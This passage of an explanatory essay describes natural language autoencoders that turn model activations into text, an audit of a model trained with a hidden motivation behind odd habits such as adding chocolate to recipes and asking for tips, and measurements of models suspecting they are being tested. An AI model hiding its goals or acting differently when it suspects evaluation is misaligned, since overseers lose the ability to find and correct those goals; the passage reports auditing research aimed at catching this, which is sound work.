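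A newer method reads goals from activations and expresses them in whole sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model. One learns to turn an activation into text, and the other learns to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the first copy when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. The rebuilt activations captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals.

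Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test on a model from the same line of work as the 2025 game. The model had dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips, all of which came from one hidden motivation. Auditors who could read its activations as text, but had no access to its training data, identified the motivation 12% to 15% of the time. Auditors without the method succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The method helped, but the auditors who used it still usually failed, and Anthropic treats the result with caution.

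The texts can be wrong, and one quoted a phrase about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the conversation. To check that a text describes something the model uses, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited it and converted the edit into a change in the model's activations. When they replaced everything about rabbits with the equivalent about mice, the model changed the rhyme it had planned about half the time. They also used the method to study whether models suspect that they are being tested. They accept that nobody can observe what a model really believes, so they compared situations in which suspicion should be more or less likely. They found signs of suspicion on 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark and in under 1% of real conversations.

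Those checks are more informative than the quality of the reconstruction, because a good reconstruction shows only that one copy of a model can recover a state from another copy's description. Suppose the hospital assistant's state represents RECORDED AS INJURED, and the first copy describes it as "a patient is injured". The second copy tends to use words the same way, so it may turn this description back into the right state, and the inspector would read a false description with a perfect score. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both copies on ordinary summaries of ordinary text, which should keep the words close to their usual meanings. But most injuries mentioned in ordinary text were also recorded, so this training may not separate the two concepts.

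An audit could apply the ranking requirement directly. The researchers would plant one goal, write down a close rival, and construct situations in which the two goals lead to different choices. They would then score the auditor's description by whether it predicts the model's choices there. Before the audit, they would also have to run the model in those situations, because training it on a description of a goal doesn't guarantee that it learned that goal rather than the rival.
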